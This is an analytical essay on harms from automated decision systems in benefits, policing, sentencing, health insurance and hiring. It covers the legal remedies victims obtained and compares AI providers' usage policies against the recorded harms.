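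The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and promised at least €30,000 to each affected parent. Roughly 70,000 people applied for help, and by 2025 officials had recognized more than 40,000 of them as victims. Many of the debts dated from a decade earlier. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had placed more than 1,000 children of affected parents outside the home, though this count doesn't show that the debts caused the placements. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, but the fine went from one part of the state to another and didn't compensate the parents.

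### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. An appeals court decision, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw), describes how the system identified fraud. The software flagged a claim and sent the person a questionnaire. If they didn't return it or chose certain multiple-choice answers, the software issued a finding of fraud, which became final unless they protested within 30 days.

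Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits long before, so the questionnaire could easily go to an old address or an account they no longer checked. The Associated Press (2017) puts the penalties at 400%, which could turn a $1,000 overpayment into a $5,000 debt.

The agency turned off the fully automated findings in August 2015 and later reviewed old cases:

| Type of case | Date of figures | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
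|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, first review | December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Fully automated, final review | August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some staff involvement, interim figures | May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |

The counts behind the 93% figure are in Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The final figures come from *UIA To Refund $20.8M After Nearly 70% Fraud Cases Overturned* (2017), a report reprinted by SBAM, a small business association. They imply that the agency eventually reversed a little over 40% of the cases with staff involvement.

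A reversal doesn't always mean that the person was innocent. In 72% of the reversed cases with staff involvement, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over three months, much as Robodebt averaged wages over a year. According to Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency dropped these cases unless the employer could supply weekly figures, which many employers couldn't or wouldn't do. Some of these claimants may have been overpaid, but the agency had accused them of fraud without evidence to show it.

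The final review covered 49,910 people, none of whom had appealed. A state fund holding fraud penalties and interest grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In August 2017, the agency announced refunds of $20.8 million. Many people spent their refunds on legal bills from fighting the accusation, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

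The state did not pay compensation beyond the refunds until 2024, when it paid $20 million to settle a class action. Lawyers received 9,989 submissions from people who thought they might qualify, but only a little over 3,000 were due to get money, according to WXYZ's *3,000+ Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud*. One reason was a 2019 Michigan Supreme Court ruling, which reduced the number of eligible people, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022).

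MiDAS is the only one of these benefits cases in which software contractors are known to have settled with the victims. In 2021 a federal judge found enough evidence that two contractors, FAST and CSG, had helped cause the harm, so the claims against them survived on the question of causation (FindLaw). *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reported that the contractors settled in January 2024. The amount they paid, if any, isn't public.

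### Home care in Arkansas

Arkansas pays for aides who help disabled people with tasks such as bathing, eating and getting out of bed. Until 2016, nurses used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help each person needed. The state then adopted an algorithm. A nurse still visited and asked a long list of questions, but the algorithm used some of the answers to assign the person to a tier, which largely determined their hours.

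*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Lecher, 2018) reports that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition hadn't improved. It also describes a separate problem with the software, errors in how it handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. Fixing those errors would have helped the people they affected, but a program working as the state intended could still leave someone without enough help to get to the toilet.

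Other people gained hours, and state officials argued that the algorithm was more consistent than nurses. That may be true, but consistency is a poor measure of harm here, because a person who loses 24 hours of care a week may suffer more than another person benefits from gaining them.

In 2018 a state judge blocked Arkansas's method for setting care hours because the state hadn't properly notified the public before adopting it. The decision didn't depend on whether the hours were adequate, so a state that followed the right procedure could have made the same cuts legally. The decision also didn't compensate people for the care they had missed. A state can't make up two years of missed baths and meals the way it can refund a false debt with interest.

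### Arrests after face-recognition matches

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, for a watch theft he hadn't committed. Facial recognition software had matched a blurry image from a store's security video to his old driver's license photo. Police then showed his picture to a security contractor who had watched the video but hadn't witnessed the theft in person, and she picked him out. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody.

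A *Washington Post* investigation in January 2025 found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face-recognition match. It also found 15 police departments that had arrested people identified by the software without independent evidence against them. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, since police don't always disclose that they used face recognition. We can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many searches police ran and how many led to correct arrests. Eyewitnesses also misidentify people, so it isn't clear whether the technology has increased wrongful arrests overall.

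Facial recognition may have changed who is misidentified as a suspect. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, tested 189 algorithms in 2019. Many falsely matched pairs of Black or Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as pairs of white faces. Later algorithms are more accurate, but searching a database of millions of photos still tends to produce someone who looks a lot like the suspect, whether or not the suspect is in the database. A witness who then sees that person's photo can easily make the same mistake as the software.

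Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024 and agreed not to arrest people based on a facial recognition match alone. He had sued the city and police officials, not the software company.

### The dispute over risk scores

Courts in many US states use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at the news organization ProPublica examined the scores that one tool, COMPAS, gave to more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who weren't arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

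Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that its scores meant roughly the same thing for both groups, a property called calibration. Among defendants with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. Both sides' figures were correct, but they conflicted because the groups had different overall rates of rearrest.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a tool labels people in two groups as high or low risk:

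| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Labeled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Labeled high risk and arrested again | 300 | 180 |
| Labeled high risk but not arrested again | 200 | 120 |

The high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, because 60% of the people who receive it are arrested again. The tool also gives the label to 60% of the people in each group who are arrested again. But it wrongly labels 200 of the 500 people in group A who are not arrested again (40%), and only 120 of the 700 in group B (17%).

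Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, gave the general formula:

*false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − v) ÷ v × c*

Here *p* is the share of the group who are arrested again, *v* is the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and *c* is the share of rearrested people whom the tool labels high-risk. If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must differ too. Setting a stricter standard for the high-risk label in group A would reduce its false positives, but then the label would be correct at different rates in the two groups, or the tool would miss a larger share of rearrested people in one of them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for numerical scores in 2016, with exceptions only when the groups have equal rearrest rates or the predictions are perfect.

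Better software can't remove this conflict unless its predictions are perfect, so somebody has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse. If a high score keeps a person in jail, there is a strong case for caring most about the people it wrongly keeps there. The data may also be biased, since being arrested isn't the same as committing a crime. If police patrol Black neighborhoods more heavily, a tool can predict arrests accurately for both groups and still exaggerate the difference in how much crime they commit.

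None of this shows that scores are worse than judges, who have to make the same predictions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) simulated bail decisions using New York City arrest records and estimated that following an algorithm could reduce the number of people jailed before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. This was only a simulation, but it means banning such tools could leave some people in jail who would otherwise go free.

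Defendants have had little success in challenging the scores. A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing his COMPAS score. Loomis argued that he couldn't test the score's accuracy because the company kept its method secret. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016, though it told judges not to let a score determine a sentence. The sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, so we can't tell whether it harmed Loomis.

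### Why governments are hard to sue

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue a US state for damages unless the state consents or Congress has validly allowed it. In *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a federal court could order Illinois to process welfare claims on time in the future but couldn't make it pay the benefits it had already wrongly withheld. Cities don't have this protection, though plaintiffs usually have to show that a city's own policy or custom caused the violation.

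People can also sue individual officials, but qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In the MiDAS case, claimants argued that agency supervisors had denied them due process, which generally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard before taking their property.

The claim looked strong at first, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 1970 that states must offer a hearing before cutting off welfare. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, let it go ahead in 2019 and said that using a computer didn't make the law less clear. But the evidence later showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when MiDAS accused them. The state took their tax refunds or wages months or years after the accusations, and they could have appealed in the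 meantime. In June 2023 the court held that no earlier case clearly covered this situation and ruled for the supervisors, without deciding whether the agency's forms were constitutional.

The $20 million settlement came from a separate case in state court. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages under the state constitution, and the parties settled within months, as SBAM's *$20M Set Aside To Settle Unemployment False Fraud Suit* (2022) reports. People in states whose courts don't allow such claims might have received only refunds.

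Discrimination law rarely provides a remedy where other law doesn't. *Sandoval* blocks most private disparate impact suits against benefits agencies and police departments, and equal protection claims require proof of intent to discriminate. A formula like Robodebt's might not count as discrimination anyway, since it mainly hurts people with irregular earnings, who aren't a protected group.

Here is how the cases turned out for the people affected:

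| Case | People affected | Who paid, and when | Did a vendor pay? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | About 433,000, according to the Federal Court | The government: refunds from 2020, compensation in 2022 and from 2026 | None was part of the settlement | Late, and partial for many |
| Dutch scandal | More than 40,000 parents, according to the government | The government, from 2021 | No known payment | Late |
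| MiDAS | 49,910 in the state's final review, not all wrongly accused | The state: refunds by 2017, damages in 2024 | Contractors settled on undisclosed terms | Late refunds; no damages for most |
| Arkansas | No reliable count of people who lost care they needed | Nobody, under the 2018 ruling | No known payment | None for past care |
| Face recognition | At least eight wrongful arrests, according to the *Washington Post* | Detroit paid Williams in 2024 | Not in Williams's case | Late for Williams; others vary |
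| Risk scores | Unknown | Nobody, in Loomis's case | No | None for Loomis |

MiDAS partly supports the view that providers follow legal exposure. The claims against the contractors outlasted those against the supervisors, who had immunity. If the state and its employees are hard to sue, a well-funded technology company is a more attractive defendant. A provider that sells directly to benefits agencies therefore has some reason to worry about lawsuits, even though the agencies may not.

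### Language models in benefits offices

Most of the evidence on language models in benefits administration concerns how accurately they interpret the rules. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Beeck Center, Georgetown University, 2025) tested models on the rules for food stamps and Medicaid. Popular chatbots had mixed results, and their readable summaries sometimes misstated the rules. Models were better at turning rules into software when researchers gave them the policy text and a detailed template, but the center still recommended human review. Newer models would probably do better.

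An agency that uses a model this way could recreate the problem in Arkansas. If the model misreads a rule while writing the code, the finished program, which runs without a language model, will apply that mistake to everyone.

Propel, which makes an app for food stamp recipients, also published tests of language models in 2025. One example was whether applicants can have savings. Federal rules limit savings, but most states have waived the limit for most households, so a model that repeats the federal rule could discourage eligible people from applying. This harm would be hard to count because the agency would have no record of a denial.

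In 2024, Nevada arranged for Google's models to draft rulings on unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts, with a human referee reviewing each draft. No published study seems to have counted people who wrongly lost benefits because of a language model, or compared a model's decisions with those of caseworkers in live cases.

### Would today's policies have applied?

None of the systems described above ran on a general-purpose language model, so no provider's usage policy would have applied to them. But an agency could build similar systems on Claude or GPT today, and the policies would restrict some much more than others.

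Robodebt might be exempt from Anthropic's human review requirement. The requirement applies when Claude determines the amount of someone's benefit, but not when it applies a fixed formula without judging the individual, and Robodebt's formula divided annual income by 26. The exemption also removes the duty to tell people that AI was involved. Anthropic's ban on illegal uses would technically have covered Robodebt, but the Australian government didn't admit that averaging income this way was unlawful until four years after the scheme began. OpenAI's rule looks stronger here because it depends on whether the agency automates a high-stakes action, not on whether the model uses judgment.

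The same exclusion could cover MiDAS's logic trees and the Arkansas tiers. It would no longer apply if Claude judged whether a claimant's written explanation was honest or decided how much help a patient needed with bathing. This limit is odd because some of the largest recorded harms came from simple rules that software applied to huge numbers of people.

In the Dutch case, officials were already reviewing the flagged applications. Anthropic could argue that someone who doesn't know why the model flagged a family can't "meaningfully review" the result. But no review of the risk score would have changed the rule that made parents repay everything.

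Anthropic's rules are much stricter for criminal justice, where it bans facial recognition and doesn't let Claude even suggest decisions. The fixed-formula exclusion applies only to the requirements for high-risk uses, so an agency couldn't use it to get around these bans. OpenAI requires human review of high-stakes actions in law enforcement. Its specific bans may not cover either of the cases above, since Williams's match came from a recording rather than real-time identification, and COMPAS uses criminal history as well as personal traits.

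The history of Anthropic's list of high-risk uses fits poorly with the view that the list follows harm. In June 2024 it included housing, where there was little measured harm, but not public benefits. By then Michigan had reversed tens of thousands of fraud findings, the Dutch government had resigned, and the Royal Commission had reported on Robodebt. A company that ranked domains by recorded harm would surely have put benefits near the top. Anthropic may have thought that few agencies were using Claude for such decisions, but legal exposure and borrowing from other lists explain the omission at least as well. Benefits agencies are hard to sue, and the EU's AI Act, which lists public benefits, had only just passed, so there had been little time to borrow from it.

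Legal exposure doesn't explain Anthropic's ban on parole and sentencing decisions nearly as well, because judges and parole boards generally have even stronger immunity than benefits officials. The severity of a wrongful prison sentence is a better explanation, and so is the bad publicity that would follow if Claude had recommended one.

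## Harm and remedies in health care

Software can hurt patients by sending help to the wrong people, or by leading an insurer to refuse care that a doctor ordered. In the best-known case of misdirected help, researchers measured the bias precisely, but no patient is known to have been compensated. Refused care has led to large lawsuits, though the "90% error rate" often quoted from them isn't really an error rate. US law also limits what most patients can recover, so legal exposure in health care can be much smaller than the harm.

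### Using cost to measure need

Many hospitals and insurers run care-management programs, which give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. Places are limited, so software picks the patients who seem to need them most. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used tool at a large teaching hospital, with records on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients.

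The tool didn't use race, and it predicted each patient's future medical costs, as designed, about equally well for both groups. But the hospital wanted to know who was sickest. Suppose two patients have the same heart disease and diabetes. One sees a cardiologist every month and costs $12,000 a year, while the other lives far from a clinic, skips appointments and costs $7,000. An accurate cost model gives the second patient a lower score, though she may need the help more.

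Black patients in the study cost about $1,800 less per year than equally sick white patients, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. The hospital automatically put forward the top 3% of patients for its program. At that cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8.

The researchers then simulated a correction by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally sick. Black patients' share of the places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%, a result that later papers such as *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* repeat. A realistic repair would raise their share by less. When the researchers trained one model to predict costs and another to predict chronic conditions, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group in the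 cost model and 26.7% in the chronic conditions model.

Doctors at the hospital could also enroll patients with lower scores, but their choices corrected only a small part of the bias.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) cautions that the study covered one algorithm at one medical center. However, the algorithm's developer found the same bias in its own data on about 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, the developer reduced the bias by 84% by predicting a mixture of cost and health.

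Later work mostly supports this explanation of the problem and refines the remedy. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) shows that when a model predicts a stand-in for need, such as cost, giving it more information can make it worse at finding the people in need, because some details predict spending but not illness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a way to spot a biased stand-in using only 1,024 patients, 3% of the data available. A hospital could therefore check for this problem with relatively little data before using a tool. Models can also be less accurate for poorer patients. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) cites studies that found this in predictions of deaths in intensive care, psychiatric readmissions and asthma attacks.

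None of this research counts how many patients got sicker because they missed out on a program. Counting them would be hard, and patients can hardly complain, since nobody tells them when the software doesn't select them. New York's regulators did write to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum made the tool, asking it to either show that the tool didn't discriminate or stop using it.

### The nH Predict lawsuits

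The best-known lawsuits over denied care concern nH Predict, another piece of software from the same company. About half of the people on Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled Americans, are in privately run Medicare Advantage plans, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). These plans often decide, in advance or during a stay, how much nursing-home or rehabilitation care to cover after someone leaves the hospital. nH Predict, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how much of this care a patient will need by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of earlier patients.

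*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) tells the story of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Lokken's estate and other patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and a similar group sued Humana a month later. Both insurers used nH Predict.

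The plaintiffs say the insurers made staff follow the software's estimates even when a patient's doctor recommended otherwise. Potter, a critic of the industry, reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted number of days. Patients also say that winning an appeal did little to help them. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), Sharon Merkley alleges that Humana denied her the same care seven times in 30 days, each time after she had won an appeal.

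The insurers deny that the software makes coverage decisions. Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* quotes a statement in which Optum calls it "a guide" for families and caregivers. Humana told the court in the *Rule 26F Report* (2025) that physicians make every decision to deny this care, using only Medicare's criteria.

No court has settled this disagreement. In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgment, but left the question itself for later. The Minnesota court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026, for asking to make the case a class action and an expected trial-ready date of December 2027. Those dates will probably slip,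 because the court told both sides in its September 1 *Scheduling Order* (2026) to propose extensions. In the Humana case, the Kentucky court's *Order* (2026) set an October 15 deadline for the class action request, with written arguments continuing until April 2027.

Carol Clemens and William Hull were suing UnitedHealth in their own names in early 2025. By September 2026, representatives of their estates had replaced them as plaintiffs, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

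### Why a 90% reversal rate isn't a 90% error rate

The plaintiffs allege that patients who appeal these denials win about 90% of the time. Many people have repeated this as "an AI with a 90% error rate", but as Potter points out, the figure covers only appealed denials.

Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, patients appeal 10 of them, and reviewers reverse 9. The reversal rate is 90%. If the reviewers were right every time, the true error rate depends on the 990 denials that nobody appealed:

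| | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials among the 10 appealed | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong denials among the 990 not appealed | 0 | 990 |
| Total wrong denials | 9 | 999 |
| Error rate | 0.9% | 99.9% |

So we can infer almost nothing about the other denials from the 90% figure. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower, because people mostly appeal when they have a strong case. But some patients with strong cases are too ill to appeal or don't know they can. The reviewers may also have seen records the insurer didn't have. In those cases, the patient deserved the care, but the insurer's decision was reasonable given the evidence it had.

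National data narrow the range only slightly. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from a health policy research group, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests, that 11.5% of the denials were appealed and that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded. If we again trust the reviewers, the lowest and highest possible error rates are:

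*lowest = 11.5% × 80.7% ≈ 9.3%*

*highest = 100% − 11.5% × 19.3% ≈ 97.8%*

The complaints put the share of patients who appeal much lower, at about 0.2%. With so few appeals, the range would be wider still.

Measuring the real error rate requires reviewing denials at random, whether or not anyone appealed. In 2022, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published such a review of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers had made in the first week of June 2019. The review estimated that 13% of denials were for care that met Medicare's coverage rules. If that rate still held in 2024, insurers would have wrongly denied about 530,000 requests that year, which is a lot of harm even though the rate is far below 90%.

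UnitedHealth says it began using nH Predict on July 1, 2019, a few weeks after the sampled denials, so we can't use the 13% to judge the software's effect there. A similar review of later denials could help measure that effect.

### Do insurers deny more because of the software?

A Senate committee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The Minnesota judge cited the committee's report when she ordered the company to produce documents from before it used nH Predict. nH Predict probably didn't cause all of the increase, because the figures include rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, and UnitedHealth gave evidence that it doesn't use the tool for those. But the committee found that denials of nursing-home stays, for which UnitedHealth does use the tool, rose about ninefold between 2019 and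 2022.

Denial rates also vary widely between insurers. In June 2026 the HHS inspector general reported on nursing-home requests to 19 Medicare Advantage insurers, using data from June 2024. The insurers denied 12% overall, but individual rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%, and the three largest insurers denied more than most of the others, 24/7 Wall St. reports. Differences in patients' needs probably don't explain so wide a range, but the figures don't show which insurers were wrong. An insurer that approves nearly everything may be paying for some unnecessary care.

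Comparing denial rates can be misleading in another way. ACOI's *Call to Action* (2026), a summary of KFF's analysis by an association of osteopathic internists, gives UnitedHealth the highest denial rate for 2024, at 12.8%, and Elevance a rate of only 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received one request per member and Elevance received three:

*UnitedHealth: 1.0 × 12.8% = 12.8 denials per 100 members*

*Elevance: 3.0 × 4.2% = 12.6 denials per 100 members*

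A patient was about as likely to run into a denial with either company.

KFF has since looked at 2025 data from a new federal reporting system. Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of requests, and 67% of appealed decisions were overturned, according to Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*. The insurers reported only combined totals, so the data don't show which kinds of care they refused or whether software was involved. There is also no good comparison with human decisions. Traditional Medicare denied 22.5% of requests in 2024, as Fierce Healthcare's *KFF* notes, but it requires advance approval for only a few services.

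### Limits on what patients can recover

Most Americans with private insurance get it through an employer. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, governs these plans unless the employer is a government or a church. A patient whose plan wrongly refuses to cover treatment can sue for the benefit itself, and a court can also award legal fees. She generally can't get damages for harm the refusal caused.

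In *Aetna Health v. Davila* (2004), Juan Davila alleged that Aetna refused to pay for the arthritis drug his doctor prescribed, and that a cheaper one gave him a severe reaction. He sued under a Texas law that made insurers liable for careless coverage decisions. The Supreme Court unanimously held that ERISA blocked the claim.

Suppose a plan wrongly refuses to cover an $8,000 scan, a tumor goes undetected for a year, and the patient loses $400,000 in earnings. Under ERISA, she can recover at most the $8,000 and her legal costs. If she never had the scan, there may be no bill to reimburse. In the exposure formula, the cost of losing is tiny compared with the harm, and few lawyers will take a case worth only $8,000.

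Medicare Advantage patients normally have to finish a long government appeals process before they can sue, and federal Medicare standards override most state laws on the same subjects. In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim excused the UnitedHealth plaintiffs from finishing their appeals. They had alleged that the company kept issuing new denials to patients who won an appeal, and paid the few patients who got near the end of the process. But he dismissed five of their seven legal claims, including insurance bad faith, because deciding them would have meant judging whether the denials were reasonable, which Medicare's rules cover.

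In the two surviving claims, the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth broke a promise about who makes coverage decisions. Its plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make them, but the plaintiffs say software did. In the Humana case, the court allowed four of eight claims to proceed on similar reasoning, including one for fraud.

This basis for liability is odd because an insurer could probably avoid such claims in future by disclosing its AI use in its plan documents, while denying the same care. Disclosing AI use probably makes lawsuits over hiring more likely, but it could remove the main surviving ground for suing an insurer.

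The possible damages don't follow the harm either. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the UnitedHealth plaintiffs say one way to measure their losses is the extra premium members paid for a plan they thought doctors ran. If a million members each overpaid by $5 a month for a year, UnitedHealth would owe $60 million, but a family that had paid for a year of nursing care would get $60, the same as a member who never got sick. As an alternative, the plaintiffs propose compensation for the broken promises. UnitedHealth now has permission to argue that courts can't second-guess premiums filed with a regulator.

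The table shows how much depends on where a patient's insurance comes from.

| Type of plan | What can a patient recover after a wrongful denial? | Do state laws on AI denials apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Employer plan that the employer funds itself | The benefit and sometimes legal fees | No |
| Employer plan bought from an insurer | The benefit and sometimes legal fees | Yes |
| Medicare Advantage | The benefit, through appeals; possibly damages for a broken contract | Probably not |
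| Plan that a person buys directly | The benefit, and in many states damages for bad faith | Yes |

### The federal rule on clinical tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 HHS issued a rule that applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and paper checklists. Since May 1, 2025, hospitals, insurers and others covered by the rule have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk that those tools discriminate.

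The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, the best-known example of the problem, didn't use race as an input, so the rule's duty to look for risky tools wouldn't have covered it. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still have applied, but a hospital that didn't know about the bias would have had little reason to act.

In October 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the duties on clinical tools in place. HHS is probably reluctant to enforce those duties, since Executive Order 14281 directs agencies to give disparate impact a low priority. Patients can't easily enforce them through lawsuits either. Courts disagree about whether patients can sue over disparate impact under Section 1557, and in 2022 the Supreme Court ruled in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* that they can't recover damages for emotional distress.

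### State laws on automated denials

Several states have responded to the lawsuits, and to reports such as those about Cigna's bulk denials, by requiring a clinician to decide. Their rules differ in strength:

- California has since January 2025 barred AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified clinician must decide, after considering the patient's own history.
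- Texas prohibits automated systems from making a decision to deny care, "wholly or partly". Its law took effect in September 2025.
- Maryland adopted limits similar to California's in October 2025.
- Nebraska has a weaker rule, in force since January 2026, under which AI can't be the sole basis for a denial.
- Arizona has required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally since July 2026.

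These laws don't cover everyone. ERISA stops states from regulating plans that employers fund themselves. Those plans cover roughly two-thirds of workers with employer insurance. Medicare Advantage has its own federal rule that a physician or other suitable professional must review a denial based on medical necessity, so if Humana's defense is true, the company did what the law already required.

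### How the providers' policies compare

Anthropic exempts wholly favorable decisions, so an insurer can let Claude approve care but needs a qualified reviewer before refusing any. This fits the harm explanation well, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without care they need, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money.

But the laws above make the same distinction. California's phrase "deny, delay, or modify" covers partial approvals, which Anthropic also excludes from its exemption. California's law took effect almost two years before Anthropic's current policy, and Anthropic's 2024 policy had no such exemption, so Anthropic may well have borrowed the idea. Legal exposure could therefore explain the distinction too, and we can't tell from this clause alone which explanation is right.

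Employer-funded plans are more informative. State laws on AI denials don't apply to them, and ERISA keeps damages low. Federal rules require such a plan to consult a health professional when a patient appeals a decision based on medical judgment, but not before the first denial. If the plan used Claude for the initial decision, Anthropic's policy would still require a qualified person to review it, because the policy lists "medical-necessity determination" without any exception for type of plan. An AI company concerned mainly with lawsuits would gain little from this requirement. That is decent evidence that the requirement follows harm or was borrowed from elsewhere, rather than following legal exposure, although a company might also find it simpler to write one rule for all insurers.

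The policy addresses misallocation less well. Anthropic lists "triage or waitlist priority" and eligibility for a care program as high-risk, so it clearly considered such decisions. But it also exempts "granting eligibility for a healthcare service or program" from review. Suppose a hospital has 300 places in a care program and asks Claude to choose the patients. Each enrollment is wholly favorable to the person who gets the place, so the hospital could argue that nobody has to review it. Yet if Claude gives a place to a healthier patient, a sicker one goes without. A reviewer who saw only the refusals might find nothing wrong with any of them, because detecting the bias requires comparing the patients who got in with those who didn't.

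The exemption for approvals works for insurance claims, where approving one patient's care rarely takes care away from another. In a program with limited places, a policy designed around harm would require a person to check approvals too. OpenAI's rule is better for such programs because it requires human review of high-stakes actions in medicine without exempting favorable ones.

The nH Predict dispute could also recur under Anthropic's policy. An insurer that used Claude to predict the length of a nursing-home stay could say, as Optum does, that the prediction was only a guide, and so claim the exclusion for internal analysis that isn't the final recommendation. If its staff still ended coverage on the predicted day, patients would be in the same position as the people now suing, and only the insurer would know how closely its staff had followed the prediction.

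## Harmful uses the policies omit and restricted uses with little recorded harm

Every domain discussed so far is on at least one provider's list. A list based on harm would also cover harmful uses outside those domains and put fewer limits on uses that rarely hurt anyone. The policies don't do either very consistently. They don't address the harm that can arise when many employers share one model, and they barely cover software that sets prices and rents. Yet they restrict legal, medical and financial advice, where recorded injuries are fairly rare.

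### When many employers share one model

Suppose 10,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 20% of them. That makes 20,000 wrong rejections in total. But the chance that all ten employers reject the same person depends on whether their software makes the same mistakes:

*independent errors: 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.00001%*

*one shared model: 20%*

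| Employers' errors | Wrong rejections | People whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20,000 | Almost certainly none |
| Partly shared | 20,000 | About 520 |
| Identical | 20,000 | 2,000 |

In the middle row, 1,500 people have résumés that all the models tend to misread, so each employer rejects 90% of them and about 7.6% of everyone else. An auditor who checked one employer at a time would find the same 20% error rate in all three rows. Discrimination law wouldn't help the 2,000 people in the last row if they came equally from every protected group.

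Researchers call this kind of sharing "algorithmic monoculture". *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes that outcomes become more uniform even when systems share only some components, such as training data or an underlying model. Two hiring products from different vendors could therefore reject many of the same people if both are built on Claude.

Creel and Hellman argue that this is wrong even if no protected group does worse than any other. In their view, one employer who turns you down for a silly reason hasn't necessarily wronged you, because you can try elsewhere. But if a whole industry adopts the same reason, every employer in it will turn you down.

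Bommasani and colleagues found signs of this among the real applicants whom pymetrics screened. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% failed the screening every time. The software rejected 41.8% of applications overall, so independent decisions would have produced a much lower figure, very roughly:

*0.418¹⁰ ≈ 0.02%*

Some of the difference may be justified, since a weak applicant should expect several rejections. The researchers also found that rejections of the fictitious applications Kline and colleagues had sent to large employers matched what independent decisions would produce. But Kline and colleagues had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, so the employers had little reason to reject the same ones.

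Applicants couldn't easily get a second chance because pymetrics reused their game results for 330 days. When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, every applicant passed at least 52. But an applicant would have needed about 25 applications to cut the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

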